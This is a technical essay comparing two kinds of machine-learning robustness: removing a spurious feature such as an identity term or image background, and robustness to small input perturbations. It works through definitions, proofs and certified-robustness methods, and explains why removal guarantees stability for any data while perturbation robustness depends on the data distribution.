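# Robustness by removing a feature and robustness to input perturbation: what each guarantees, and for which data

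## Two ways of making a model robust

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a comment or a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as "toxic" or "dog". A model is robust if its predictions stay correct when something that shouldn't matter changes. Developers can try to make a model robust by finding a feature that misleads it and removing that feature from the input. They can also keep the whole input, train the model to withstand small changes anywhere in it, and test the model against such changes. People call the model robust in either case, and one formula can describe both methods. With the first method, the claim of robustness applies to any data, while with the second it applies only to data like those used in the test.

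### Two features that mislead

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, reported that one such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. A Stanford AI Lab blog post argues that "some people are Muslim" and "some people are Christian" should get the same score, but a trained network gives different scores to sentences that differ only in the group they name. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) explains that hate speech in the training data often mentions protected groups, so the name of a group becomes statistically associated with the label "toxic", and the classifier flags neutral or even anti-racist comments.

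Large language models have reduced this problem without eliminating it. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, filling each template with the names of seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless text) above 0.95. But on the 325 hateful templates, swapping only the group name changed the verdict in 0.9% of templates for the most consistent model and 10.5% for the least consistent. The typical mistake has also changed. Differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared when the wording was the same for every group, but two of the models missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups.

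In images, the misleading feature is often the background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) sorted photographs into nine broad classes and trained models on the backgrounds alone, with the objects blacked out or covered over. These models picked the right class about 40 to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that suited them less and less. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 vision models tested, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and the worst-matched backgrounds.

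The group's name and the background are spurious features, meaning inputs that correlate with the correct answer in the training data but should not affect the prediction. The rest of the comment and the object in the photograph are core features, the inputs that bear on the correct answer. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia but relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. At a new hospital, the tokens can stop correlating with pneumonia even though the disease looks the same.

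Whether a feature is spurious is a judgement about the task that the data cannot settle, and every guarantee about a spurious feature assumes that judgement. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", because people use only the first as an insult, so the swapped word is relevant to the answer. Image backgrounds may also be relevant, since Xiao and colleagues found that standard models needed the background to classify about 35% of their test images correctly.

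### Error, robust error and the data behind them

Here z stands for the core features, s for the spurious feature and y for the correct answer. A model M takes z and s and returns a prediction M(z, s). The data distribution gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer, in training or in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data distribution in a model's training or testing and the one in its use. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction's error, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

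Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, define two quantities with these symbols:

Error(M) = E[loss(y, M(z, s))]

RobustError(M) = E[max over s′ of loss(y, M(z, s′))]

The E stands for the average over a data distribution. Error is the average loss on unmodified inputs. Robust error is the average of each input's highest loss over all possible values s′ of the spurious feature, with z and y held fixed. If the loss is always 0 or 1, robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

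Suppose half of all comments are insults and half are harmless remarks about a religious group. A classifier flags every insult, and it also flags harmless remarks that name Muslims but not those that name Christians. In the test data all the harmless remarks name Christians, so the error is 0. The robust error is 1/2, because changing the group named to Muslims makes the prediction wrong for every harmless remark. If new users join the site and half of the harmless remarks now name Muslims, the error rises to 1/4 while the robust error stays at 1/2. But if harmless remarks grow to nine in ten comments, the robust error rises to 0.9. Taking the maximum over s′ removes the dependence on how often each value of s occurs, but not the dependence on how often each z and y occur.

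The image experiments measure both kinds of error. When Xiao and colleagues gave each object a background from a random class, accuracy fell by 6 to 22 points depending on the model. This is a change in ordinary error under one shift. They also searched for the most damaging background for each object, which corresponds to the maximum over s′, and for 87.5% of the objects some background led the model to predict the background's class. The toxicity results also give a lower bound on robust error. Every version of a hateful template is hateful, so at least one prediction is wrong in each flip that Wang and Song counted. The model that flipped most often therefore has a robust error of at least 10.5% on those templates.

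Robust error is stricter than the swap test, which changes only s and checks whether the prediction changes. Garg and colleagues turned this test into a fairness criterion for text, under which any swap of identity terms may change the score by no more than a set tolerance. A classifier that labels every comment harmless always passes, but its robust error is high on data where insults are common, because robust error counts wrong predictions as well as ones that change.

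### The full model and the core model

Khani and Liang compare two models that come out of the same training procedure. The full model learns from both z and s. Training picks the M that minimises

Σ loss(M(zᵢ, sᵢ), yᵢ) + λC(M),

where the sum runs over the training examples, C(M) measures how complex the model is and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. The core model learns from z alone:

Σ loss(M(zᵢ, 0), yᵢ) + λC(M).

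The zero is a placeholder that fills the slot for s in every example, in training and in use, so it carries no information. Garg and colleagues do the equivalent for text by replacing every identity term with one special token, a method they call blindness. The classifier can still detect that a comment names some group, but not which one.

The core model does not use s, so changing s does not affect its predictions, and its robust error equals its error, as Khani and Liang note when they define robust error. That error can still be large. The full model's robust error can be much higher than its error, and the gap measures how heavily its predictions depend on s.

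The notation requires s to be a separate part of the input. An identity term nearly meets this requirement, since software can find the word and mask it. An image background doesn't, because the background and the object share the same pixels and someone has to decide where one ends and the other begins.

### Small changes to the whole input

Research on input perturbation starts from a different failure. Image classifiers can change their answer after alterations too faint for people to see. Here the analyst does not name a misleading feature. Any part of the input x may change, provided the total change stays within a fixed distance ε. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard definition, which in the present notation reads

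RobustError_ε(M) = E[max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(y, M(x′))].

The bars denote a distance that the analyst must choose. One common choice lets every pixel change by at most ε, while another limits the straight-line distance between the two images. Zhao stresses that this choice is part of the modelling assumption, since different distances define "small" differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust error of this kind is never lower than ordinary error, and that the two are equal when ε is 0.

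One definition of robust error covers both cases. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define it for any perturbation map U, which assigns to each input x the set U(x) of changed inputs the model must also get right. For a spurious feature s, U(z, s) contains every pair (z, s′). For input perturbation, U(x) contains everything within ε of x. Robust error depends on both U and the data distribution D, so a figure for it means little without both.

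The two sets of changes overlap very little in practice. Replacing a beach with a forest changes most of the pixels in a photograph, by far more than any imperceptible ε. Faint noise over the object is well within ε, but swapping backgrounds cannot produce it. A model can therefore be robust to one set of changes and fragile to the other, so removing the background does not justify a claim that the model resists pixel noise.

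### Where the distinction comes from

Khani and Liang first posted their paper in December 2020, and it appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in 2021, according to Khani's publication page. It is mainly about how much accuracy is lost when a feature is removed, and for whom. At the end of the related-work section, where they separate their approach from work on perturbed inputs, Khani and Liang distinguish the two kinds of robustness in two sentences, without a proof or an example. They write that "by removing s, we have a robust model independent of the data distribution", and that "robustness to input perturbation always depends on the distribution".

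A property of a model is distribution-independent if it holds for every data distribution, so no data are needed to establish it. It is distribution-dependent if it holds only for the distribution on which someone measured or proved it. Khani and Liang classify feature removal as distribution-independent and input perturbation as distribution-dependent, but both classifications need testing.

The half of the claim about removal is plausible for the stability of predictions, because if s never enters the model, a swap cannot change the predictions, whatever the mix of comments. It cannot hold for accuracy, because the core model's error is an average over the data and changes when the data change.

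The half of the claim about perturbation is that robustness always depends on the data distribution. Zhao states the same view, that robust risk (another name for robust error) "is also distribution dependent", because the worst case is taken only within the neighbourhood of each example and then averaged over examples from the data distribution. A low value therefore means that predictions are stable around typical data, but it does not measure stability in the rest of the input space. This argument is convincing for a measured average. It does not settle whether every guarantee against small changes must depend on data, including one derived from the model's weights alone.

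Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, up to a constant factor, robust learning needs the same worst-case number of training examples as ordinary learning. The result is "distribution-free" in that it holds whatever the distribution, but it covers only future examples from the same distribution as the training sample. It describes a learning procedure, and it does not make the finished model's robust error carry over to other data.

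### Two meanings of "robust to feature removal"

The phrase "robust to feature removal" can describe a model that developers made robust by removing a feature, or one that keeps working when a feature goes missing. The second usage is older in this literature. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) wanted classifiers that do not put too much weight on any single input, because sensors fail and the behaviour of features changes over time. They were concerned with the accidental loss of a useful feature, whereas Khani and Liang study the deliberate removal of a misleading one.

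The two ways of making a model robust call for different comparisons. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compares models trained on text and images but given only text in use with models trained on text alone. Both kinds receive the same input for prediction, but the first could learn during training to depend on combinations of text and image. The drop in performance when the image is removed reflects those dependencies as well as the lost information, and it is especially large in models with components that explicitly combine the two inputs.

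The same contrast applies to s. Setting s to zero in a trained full model makes its predictions ignore s, but it does not produce the core model. The full model's weights on z were fitted to work together with s, and they may predict badly without it. The core model avoids this problem because it was fitted without s.

Claims about missing features also rest on assumptions about data. *MIRRAMS* (2025) presents a training method for tables with missing entries, where the pattern of missing entries in use is unknown and differs from the pattern in training. The method deletes further entries from the training data to simulate the gaps the model will meet later. If the simulated gaps are a poor match for the real ones, performance can suffer. A claim that a model is "robust to the removal of s" may therefore hold for every data distribution, or only if the missing entries follow an assumed pattern.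 Which of these it means depends on whether s was present in training.

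## Stating and proving what removal guarantees

The claim that a toxicity classifier "is robust to religion" cannot be checked until the developer specifies which words count as naming a religion, whether the score or only the final label must stay the same, and whether "robust" means that predictions are stable or that they are correct. Once these are specified, the part about stability has a short proof that uses no data.

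### Writing the claim down

For a removed feature s, the claim is:

For every z, and for any two values s and s′ in S, M(z, s) = M(z, s′).

S is the list of values that s can take, such as the identity terms that the masking software recognises. M is the whole system in use, from the raw comment to the score, including the masking code. The claim doesn't involve y or any probability, so nobody needs to know the correct answers or how often each religion comes up.

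The lists matter as much as the equation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check properties of parts of transformers, the type of network used in language models. One property is that two inputs get the same decision if they differ only in a way irrelevant to the task. The paper's claim includes the domain of inputs and the definition of "irrelevant". Similarly, a proof about seven religions in S doesn't cover an eighth that the masking software fails to recognise.

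Computer security researchers have long called this property noninterference. A program satisfies it if its secret inputs cannot influence its public output. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat attributes such as race and gender as the secret inputs, and their definition is the equation above in different notation. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, use the term causal fairness for the equivalent property of a neural network. They stress that this property is global, meaning that it concerns all inputs, unlike robustness to perturbation. *FairQuant* (2024) explains that the standard verification tools for neural networks can't certify causal fairness because they check robustness to perturbation, "a fundamentally different property".

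### Three statements and their proofs

(1) The core model gives the same prediction for every value of s.

The system replaces s with the placeholder 0 before the model runs. The model therefore receives (z, 0) for both (z, s) and (z, s′), and outputs M(z, 0). This output depends only on z, so we write it as h(z).

(2) Under every data distribution, the core model's robust error with respect to s equals its error.

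Take one example with core features z and correct answer y. Whichever value s′ an adversary picks, the loss is loss(y, h(z)). The largest of several equal numbers is that same number, so

max over s′ of loss(y, M(z, s′)) = loss(y, h(z)).

Robust error is the average of the left side, and error is the average of the right side. The two sides are equal on every example, so their averages are equal no matter how often each example occurs.

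This is why Khani and Liang could report the core model's robust accuracy without searching for harmful values of s. In one experiment they predicted from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The core model's accuracy and robust accuracy were both 82.5%. The full model was right on 83.5% of unmodified inputs, but its robust accuracy was 66.7%. In detecting toxic comments, the core model scored 89.0% on both measures, while the full model had an accuracy of 90.1% and a robust accuracy of 74.9%.

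Equal errors on a single dataset would prove much less. Suppose a model copies s, and in some dataset s is always wrong. The model's error and robust error are then both 1, even though its predictions depend only on s. Equality implies statement (1) only if the errors are equal under every distribution. Suppose swapping s for s′ changed the prediction at some z. Then on a distribution containing only that z and s, with the model's original prediction as the correct answer, the error would be 0 and the robust error would be 1.

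(3) The core model's error is the same under all data distributions that share the same joint distribution of z and y.

The joint distribution gives the probability P(z, y) of each combination of core features and correct answer. Let P(s | z, y) be the probability of each value of s given that combination. Then

Error = Σ P(z, y) Σ P(s | z, y) loss(y, h(z)) = Σ P(z, y) loss(y, h(z)),

where the outer sums run over z and y and the inner sum over s. The loss doesn't involve s, so it comes out of the inner sum, and the probabilities left inside add up to 1. The spurious feature can become rarer, stop correlating with y or reverse its correlation, and the error does not move.

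The three statements do not imply that the error is low. A classifier that labels every comment harmless satisfies all of them, and so does a full model whose developers set s to zero after training.

The error can also rise for reasons unrelated to s, for instance when some correct answers become more common and others less, as *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out. Some values of z are also harder than others. According to *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), the hardest ones determine the worst-case loss of a predictor that ignores the spurious features, since a new distribution can consist mostly of them. If h is wrong for even one possible combination of z and y, the core model has an error of 1 on a distribution made up only of that combination.

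### A worked example

Let y take one of two equally likely values. The core feature z matches y 80% of the time, the spurious feature s matches y 95% of the time, and z and s are independent given y.

The probability that s is right and z is wrong is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. So when z and s disagree, s is right about 83% of the time. The best full model therefore always predicts from s, while the core model predicts from z. The full model's accuracy equals the reliability of s in use, even if that differs from 0.95.

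| Conditions in use | Full model's accuracy | Core model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95% | 80% |
| s matches y 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| s matches y 10% of the time | 10% | 80% |
| z matches y 60% of the time, s as in training | 95% | 60% |
| Worst value of s for every input (robust accuracy) | 0% | 80% |

Removing s lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points as long as the data stay as they were in training. The models are equally accurate when the reliability of s drops to 80%, and below that the core model is more accurate.

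The full model's robust accuracy is 0% because for every input there is a value of s that makes it wrong. Its accuracy in use would fall to 0% only if s were wrong every time. This worst case is realistic for a spam filter, because spammers choose their words to get past it. It is less realistic for chest X-rays, because nobody places the metal tokens in them to fool a classifier.

When the reliability of z falls to 60%, statements (1) and (2) still hold, and the core model's error and robust error are both 40%. Statement (3) no longer applies, because the joint distribution of z and y has changed. Developers could easily miss this change because each value of z still appears half the time. They would need new examples with correct labels to detect it, since the inputs alone look normal.

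The example also shows that a model can satisfy the three statements while doing no better than chance. Setting s to zero in the trained full model leaves no information to base an answer on, so the model gives the same answer every time. Its robust accuracy is 50%, however s behaves.

### Verifying the claim without a test set

Statement (1) is about the system's code, so a reviewer can verify it by reading the code. The reviewer lists every input the model receives and traces each one back to the raw data to check that no step computes it from s. The step that removes s must run on every request, both in training and in use, and insert the same placeholder each time. The reviewer also checks the steps after the model, because a separate decision threshold for each group would make the output depend on s again. If s enters at none of these points, statement (1) holds and the other two follow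 from it. The developer needs test data only to measure the error.

A swap test is still worth running, because a single changed prediction exposes a bug in the masking. We learn little when a core model passes, though, because it can hardly fail. *CAFÉ* (2025) observes that perturbation tests detect nothing once a feature has been removed from the inputs, even if its influence survives in stand-in features. The inspection also requires s to be a separate input, which an image background isn't.

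Equal outcomes between groups also don't show that a program ignores group membership. Teuber and Beckert give the example of a program with two inputs, a person's group and one unprotected attribute, each of which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The program returns "true" when the two numbers match. Both groups get "true" half the time, but changing a person's group always reverses the decision. If the unprotected attribute were 1 for 90% of people, the rates would become 90% for one group and 10% for the other. More generally, Fawkes (2023) proves in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that a model whose predictions don't respond to s satisfies certain independence conditions in the data, but that a model can satisfy those conditions and still respond to s to any degree.

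Sometimes the system needs s for another purpose and can't delete it. The German government publishes a Java program for calculating wage tax, and the program takes a person's religion as an input because it also calculates church tax. Teuber and Beckert checked whether a programming error might let religion affect the wage tax. They couldn't test every case because the program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any whole number. Instead, they ran an automatic analysis tool on the code for 2015 to 2023 and proved that religion had no influence on the wage tax. They also warn that developers may use such a proof as a seal of approval, and recommend publishing it with all its assumptions.

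Neural networks are harder to analyse than ordinary code, but the same kind of proof is possible for small ones. Urban and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that approves or denies credit from two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. The analysis proves that age makes no difference for amounts up to 0.5. It finds that age matters for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, and it leaves larger amounts unexamined because analysing them would exceed its computing budget. The proof for small amounts holds for any population of applicants, but the share of inputs in the affected range depends on the population. That share is 21% if every amount is equally common, and higher if applicants often request amounts in that range.

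Developers can also require only that predictions change little. *SMiLE* (2025) describes a training method that keeps a network's outputs within a fixed tolerance τ of each other when only a protected input such as race differs. Statement (2) then becomes an inequality. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the output, the robust error is at most the error plus Lτ, again under every distribution. But when an output is close to the decision threshold, a change within τ can still change the final label.

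### Training for the loss of any K features

The core model in the example uses only z, so if z is missing, its predictions are no better than guesses. Globerson and Roweis train classifiers to handle missing features. They assume that up to K features of each example may be missing when the classifier is used, that nobody knows in advance which ones, and that a missing feature appears as a zero.

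Their classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total, with y equal to +1 or −1. For training example i, the worst-case loss is

worstᵢ(w) = max over αᵢ of [1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ))]₊.

Here w holds the weights and xᵢ the features. The vector αᵢ has a 1 for each of the K deleted features and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero, so the loss is zero only if the prediction is right by a margin of at least 1. Training picks the weights that minimise

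½‖w‖² + C Σ worstᵢ(w),

where the sum runs over the training examples and C sets how much their losses count against the size of the weights. The worst deletion is easy to find. It consists of the K features with the highest values of yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, which are the ones that contribute most to the right answer. The computer therefore doesn't have to try every combination, and the whole problem becomes a quadratic program, a standard type that software can solve efficiently.

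The proof of statement (2) fails at the first step for this classifier. The classifier's output depends on which features are left, so the maximum is taken over values that can differ. The damage from the worst deletion depends on how often the remaining features in the data indicate the right answer.

The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose z, s and y are coded as +1 or −1, and a linear classifier gives z a weight of 1 and s a weight of 2. With both features present, it predicts the value of s, which is correct 95% of the time. If an adversary can delete one feature from each example, the prediction is guaranteed to be correct only when both features match y, because if only one matches, the adversary deletes it. Accuracy is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. If s later matches y only 10% of the time, the same classifier's accuracy against this adversary is 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%. The core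 model's robust accuracy with respect to s is 80% before and after that change.

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, make the dependence on data explicit. They define the risk of a linear classifier as the probability, under a distribution D, that some permitted deletion makes it wrong. Since D is unknown, they estimate this risk from a training sample and prove a bound on it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, the risk is at most

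ℓ + √(2ℓβ / (m − 1)) + 2β / (m − 1).

Here ℓ is the share of training examples on which the worst deletion leaves too small a margin, and β grows with the number of features but only logarithmically with m. The bound tightens with more data, but it applies only to new examples from D, so it gives no protection if s starts to behave differently.

Globerson and Roweis also used data to choose K, trying different values on a separate sample with the same kind of deletions as the test set. When they deleted 50 random pixels from images of the digits 4 and 7, training with K = 25 worked best, presumably because random deletions do less harm than the worst-case ones the method prepares for. In a spam experiment with 185 word features, their classifier beat a standard one until about 20 words were missing. Beyond that, both did no better than always guessing the more common class. In *Dataset Shift*,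 edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors state the underlying assumption that the test data differ from the training data only by a known class of changes, in their case deletions.

Recent work still establishes this kind of robustness by measurement. *Pan-FM* (2026) presents a medical model that uses data on seven organs, and measures its accuracy across 13 groups of diseases after removing the data on each organ and on each of the 21 possible pairs. Accuracy was nearly the same whichever pair was missing, while a comparison model did much worse without the data on fat tissue. The result covers patients like those in the test, with data missing for one or two organs.

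In other studies, the conclusion depends on the data. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026) tests forecasting models trained with some of their outside variables randomly hidden. On electricity prices, leaving out this training raised one model's degradation under noise from 11% to 29%, but the size of the benefit varied across the study's three domains. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026), every model looked robust on three common benchmarks until 85 to 90% of the features were missing. A good score on such easy benchmarks is weak evidence of which model would cope with missing features on other data.

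Training a model to cope with missing features can also make it rely on a misleading one. Dekel and colleagues favour classifiers that spread their weight over as many features as possible, so that the classifier still works if any one feature is lost. If s is among the inputs, it gets some of that weight. A developer who worries about both problems can remove s first and then train the core model to cope with missing core features. The three statements about s still hold for that model, but the developer has to test its accuracy when parts of z are missing.

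## Measuring robustness to perturbation and naming the data it holds for

A core model's robust error equals its error because swapping s never changes the prediction. But any useful classifier, however well trained, has some possible inputs so close to its decision boundary that a change to the whole input within ε flips the prediction. Robust error to such changes depends on how often these inputs occur, so it is a property of the model and the data distribution together.

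### Two close inputs with different answers

Suppose a classifier F assigns class A to input a and class B to input b. On any path from a to b with steps no longer than ε, the class must change on at least one step. The two ends of that step, u and v, are within ε of each other, and F classifies them differently.

If a data distribution contains only u, and F(u) is the correct answer, then F has error 0 but robust error 1, because an adversary can always replace u with v. The proof works for every F that gives at least two answers and for every ε above 0. The only requirement on the input space is that it is connected, meaning it has no gaps, so a chain of short steps joins any two inputs.

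Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give a version of this proof and illustrate it with a classifier that takes a single number as input. They train it on five examples, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The trained classifier gets all five right and switches its answer at about 0.695. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can flip the answer only for inputs between about 0.595 and 0.795. One of the five training examples, 0.7, lies in that range, so the robust error on the training data is 20%. If every input in use lies between 0.6 and 0.79 and the classifier still classifies them all correctly, the error stays at 0 but the robust error rises to 100%.

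Real inputs often come in discrete steps. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is 1/255. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that the result still holds as long as ε is at least one step. The same is true of text, because editing one character at a time can turn any comment into any other. If a classifier gives different answers to two comments, some single edit along the way must change its answer.

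### Groups and chains

This proof doesn't apply to removal because the relation "differs only in s" divides inputs into separate groups. Each group contains all the versions of one comment, with "Muslim", "Christian" and so on in the same slot. An adversary can swap these words any number of times without moving the comment to another group. A classifier can therefore give the same answer throughout each group and still distinguish between groups, which makes it both stable and useful.

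Changes of at most ε can add up to a much larger change. If each step can change every colour value by up to 8/255, a common choice of ε, 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other. A classifier that kept its answer at every step would have to give the same answer for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a ship.

"Differs only in s" is an equivalence relation, but "within ε" is not, because it isn't transitive. The size of the change doesn't matter. Replacing one religion with another may alter many characters, but a model can still give the same answer after every such replacement. A model that gives more than one answer must change its answer after some one-character edit, because a series of these edits can turn any input into any other.

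### Testing the word "always"

The two-point proof supports Khani and Liang's claim that this robustness "always" depends on the distribution, as long as the classifier must answer every input and gives at least two answers. Outside those conditions, there are exceptions.

The simplest is a constant classifier, like the one that labels every comment harmless, but nobody would use it.

A classifier can also withhold an answer when an input is too close to the decision boundary. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, 2021) build networks with an extra output that means "no reliable answer". They prove that two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer unless at least one gets this extra output. The guarantee holds for all inputs, so it doesn't depend on a dataset.

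The construction relies on a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Let fᵢ(x) be the score for class i. A Lipschitz bound Kᵢ satisfies

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ Kᵢ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Leino and colleagues calculate such a bound from the weights alone, by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The network then answers j only if

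fⱼ(x) > fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every other class i.

A change within ε can lower the score for j by at most Kⱼε and raise the score for a rival i by at most Kᵢε, so i cannot overtake j if j leads by more than (Kⱼ + Kᵢ)ε. For example, if Kⱼ and Kᵢ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, j must lead by more than 1.

The bound on the rate of change holds for any data distribution. The lead it is used to protect varies by input and shrinks to zero where the answer switches, so how often the network refuses to answer depends on the distribution. It would refuse every time on data concentrated near the switch.

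Other methods give the same kind of conditional guarantee. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the lowest confidence above which no permitted change can alter a network's prediction of a given class, whatever the input. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) finds a region where a tree-based classifier is stable, without using any data, and shows how to make it abstain elsewhere. Both guarantees cover every input that meets the condition, but finding out how many inputs do requires data. A developer who calls a model "globally robust" should say which property they mean, because *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition.

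Izza and Marques-Silva call efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile". Their conclusion follows if a certificate has to cover every input with the same ε. But the definition they quote from earlier work requires a guarantee only within some set around each input, and that set can shrink as the input approaches the point where the model's prediction changes. Such certificates exist and are true of the inputs they cover. The criticism does apply to anyone who certifies a sample of test inputs and then declares the whole model robust.

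Another exception depends on which answer counts as correct for the changed input x′. The usual definition compares the prediction for x′ with the correct answer for the original input x. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, prefer to compare it with the correct answer for x′. Under their definition, a classifier that is right about every possible input has a robust error of 0 under every distribution.

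Learning from data does not guarantee such a classifier, as Gourdeau and colleagues show with a small example. The inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer is either the first bit or the second. In the data these two bits always agree, so no number of examples reveals which rule is right. An adversary who flips one of them makes the two rules disagree, and whatever the classifier answers is wrong under one rule. For at least one of the rules, its robust error is therefore 1/2 or more. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every nontrivial class of rules, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that it carries over to inputs made of real numbers. Hanneke and Shaeiri's positive result doesn't conflict with this, because it uses the correct answer for the original input.

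### Certificates for one input and averages over many

A certificate for a single input x is a proof that the model's prediction stays the same for every input within radius r of x. It depends only on the model and x, so it remains valid whatever data arrive later. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certified radius r is at least ε. It is an average over a data distribution, so it can change when the data change.

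Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain certificates, shows how the radius depends on the input. The system makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025) gives the radius as

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, bounds of 99% and 1% give a radius of about 0.58, while 60% and 40% give 0.06. Certified accuracy at a fixed ε falls if the data in use contain more inputs whose noisy copies get different answers.

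A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, and not to the original model, as *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out. It is also probabilistic, because the system estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that existing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1% but need thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model per image. The paper describes even this error rate as unacceptable for security-critical uses and uses Lipschitz bounds instead, in models with up to billions of parameters.

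A certified prediction can be wrong, just as a core model's stable prediction can. Certified accuracy counts a wrong certified prediction as a failure, but only if the test set contains inputs where this happens, with their correct labels.

Without a certificate, developers measure robust accuracy by attacking the model, usually with a program that searches for the most damaging change within ε. The attack may miss a change that causes an error, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because the model may be stable on inputs that the method fails to certify.

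The two figures often differ in other ways as well. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the robustness measured by attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of the gap arises because the attack figure leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts both these errors and abstentions as failures. If a model is right on 90% of inputs and withstands the attack on 80% of those, the attack figure is 80%, but robust accuracy over all inputs is 72%. The attacks also limited the change to each feature separately, while the certificates limited the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs.

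The choice of ε and distance can matter more than the choice of model. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports these results for a single model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Permitted change | How tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unmodified images | 81.6% |
| Straight-line distance up to 36/255 | Certificate | 70.6% |
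| Straight-line distance up to 72/255 | Certificate | 57.2% |
| Straight-line distance up to 108/255 | Certificate | 42.5% |
| Each colour value by up to 2/255 | Attack | 68.8% |
| Each colour value by up to 8/255 | Attack | 21.0% |

It would be accurate to call this model 71% robust or 21% robust. The 8/255 in the last row allows a larger total change than 108/255, the largest distance in the certificates, because it applies to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 443/255, four times as far.

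Certificates for other kinds of change can be just as sensitive to the strength of the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests classifiers against changes such as shear, which slants an image. Of 100 images that the classifier got right without shear, the method certified 76 at a strength of 0.1 and only 4 at 0.2. An image counted as certified only if the proof finished within 20 minutes.

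That work describes the changes as "real-world distribution shifts", and so does a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The benchmark requires a proof that a classifier correctly classifies every sheared version of one fixed image. Such a proof doesn't cover the kind of distribution shift in Khani and Liang's claim, where the mix of images changes.

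### Distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size up to ε if inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart and ε is no larger than r.

Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If an adversary moves an input by less than r, the input is less than r from its own class and still more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Pairs like u and v still exist, but they lie between the classes, where this distribution has no data.

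Separation is also necessary. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives two inputs different answers and is robust within ε at both, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart.

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, which makes r 0.106. That is more than three times the usual ε of 0.031, or 8/255. They found similar results in the other datasets after removing a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

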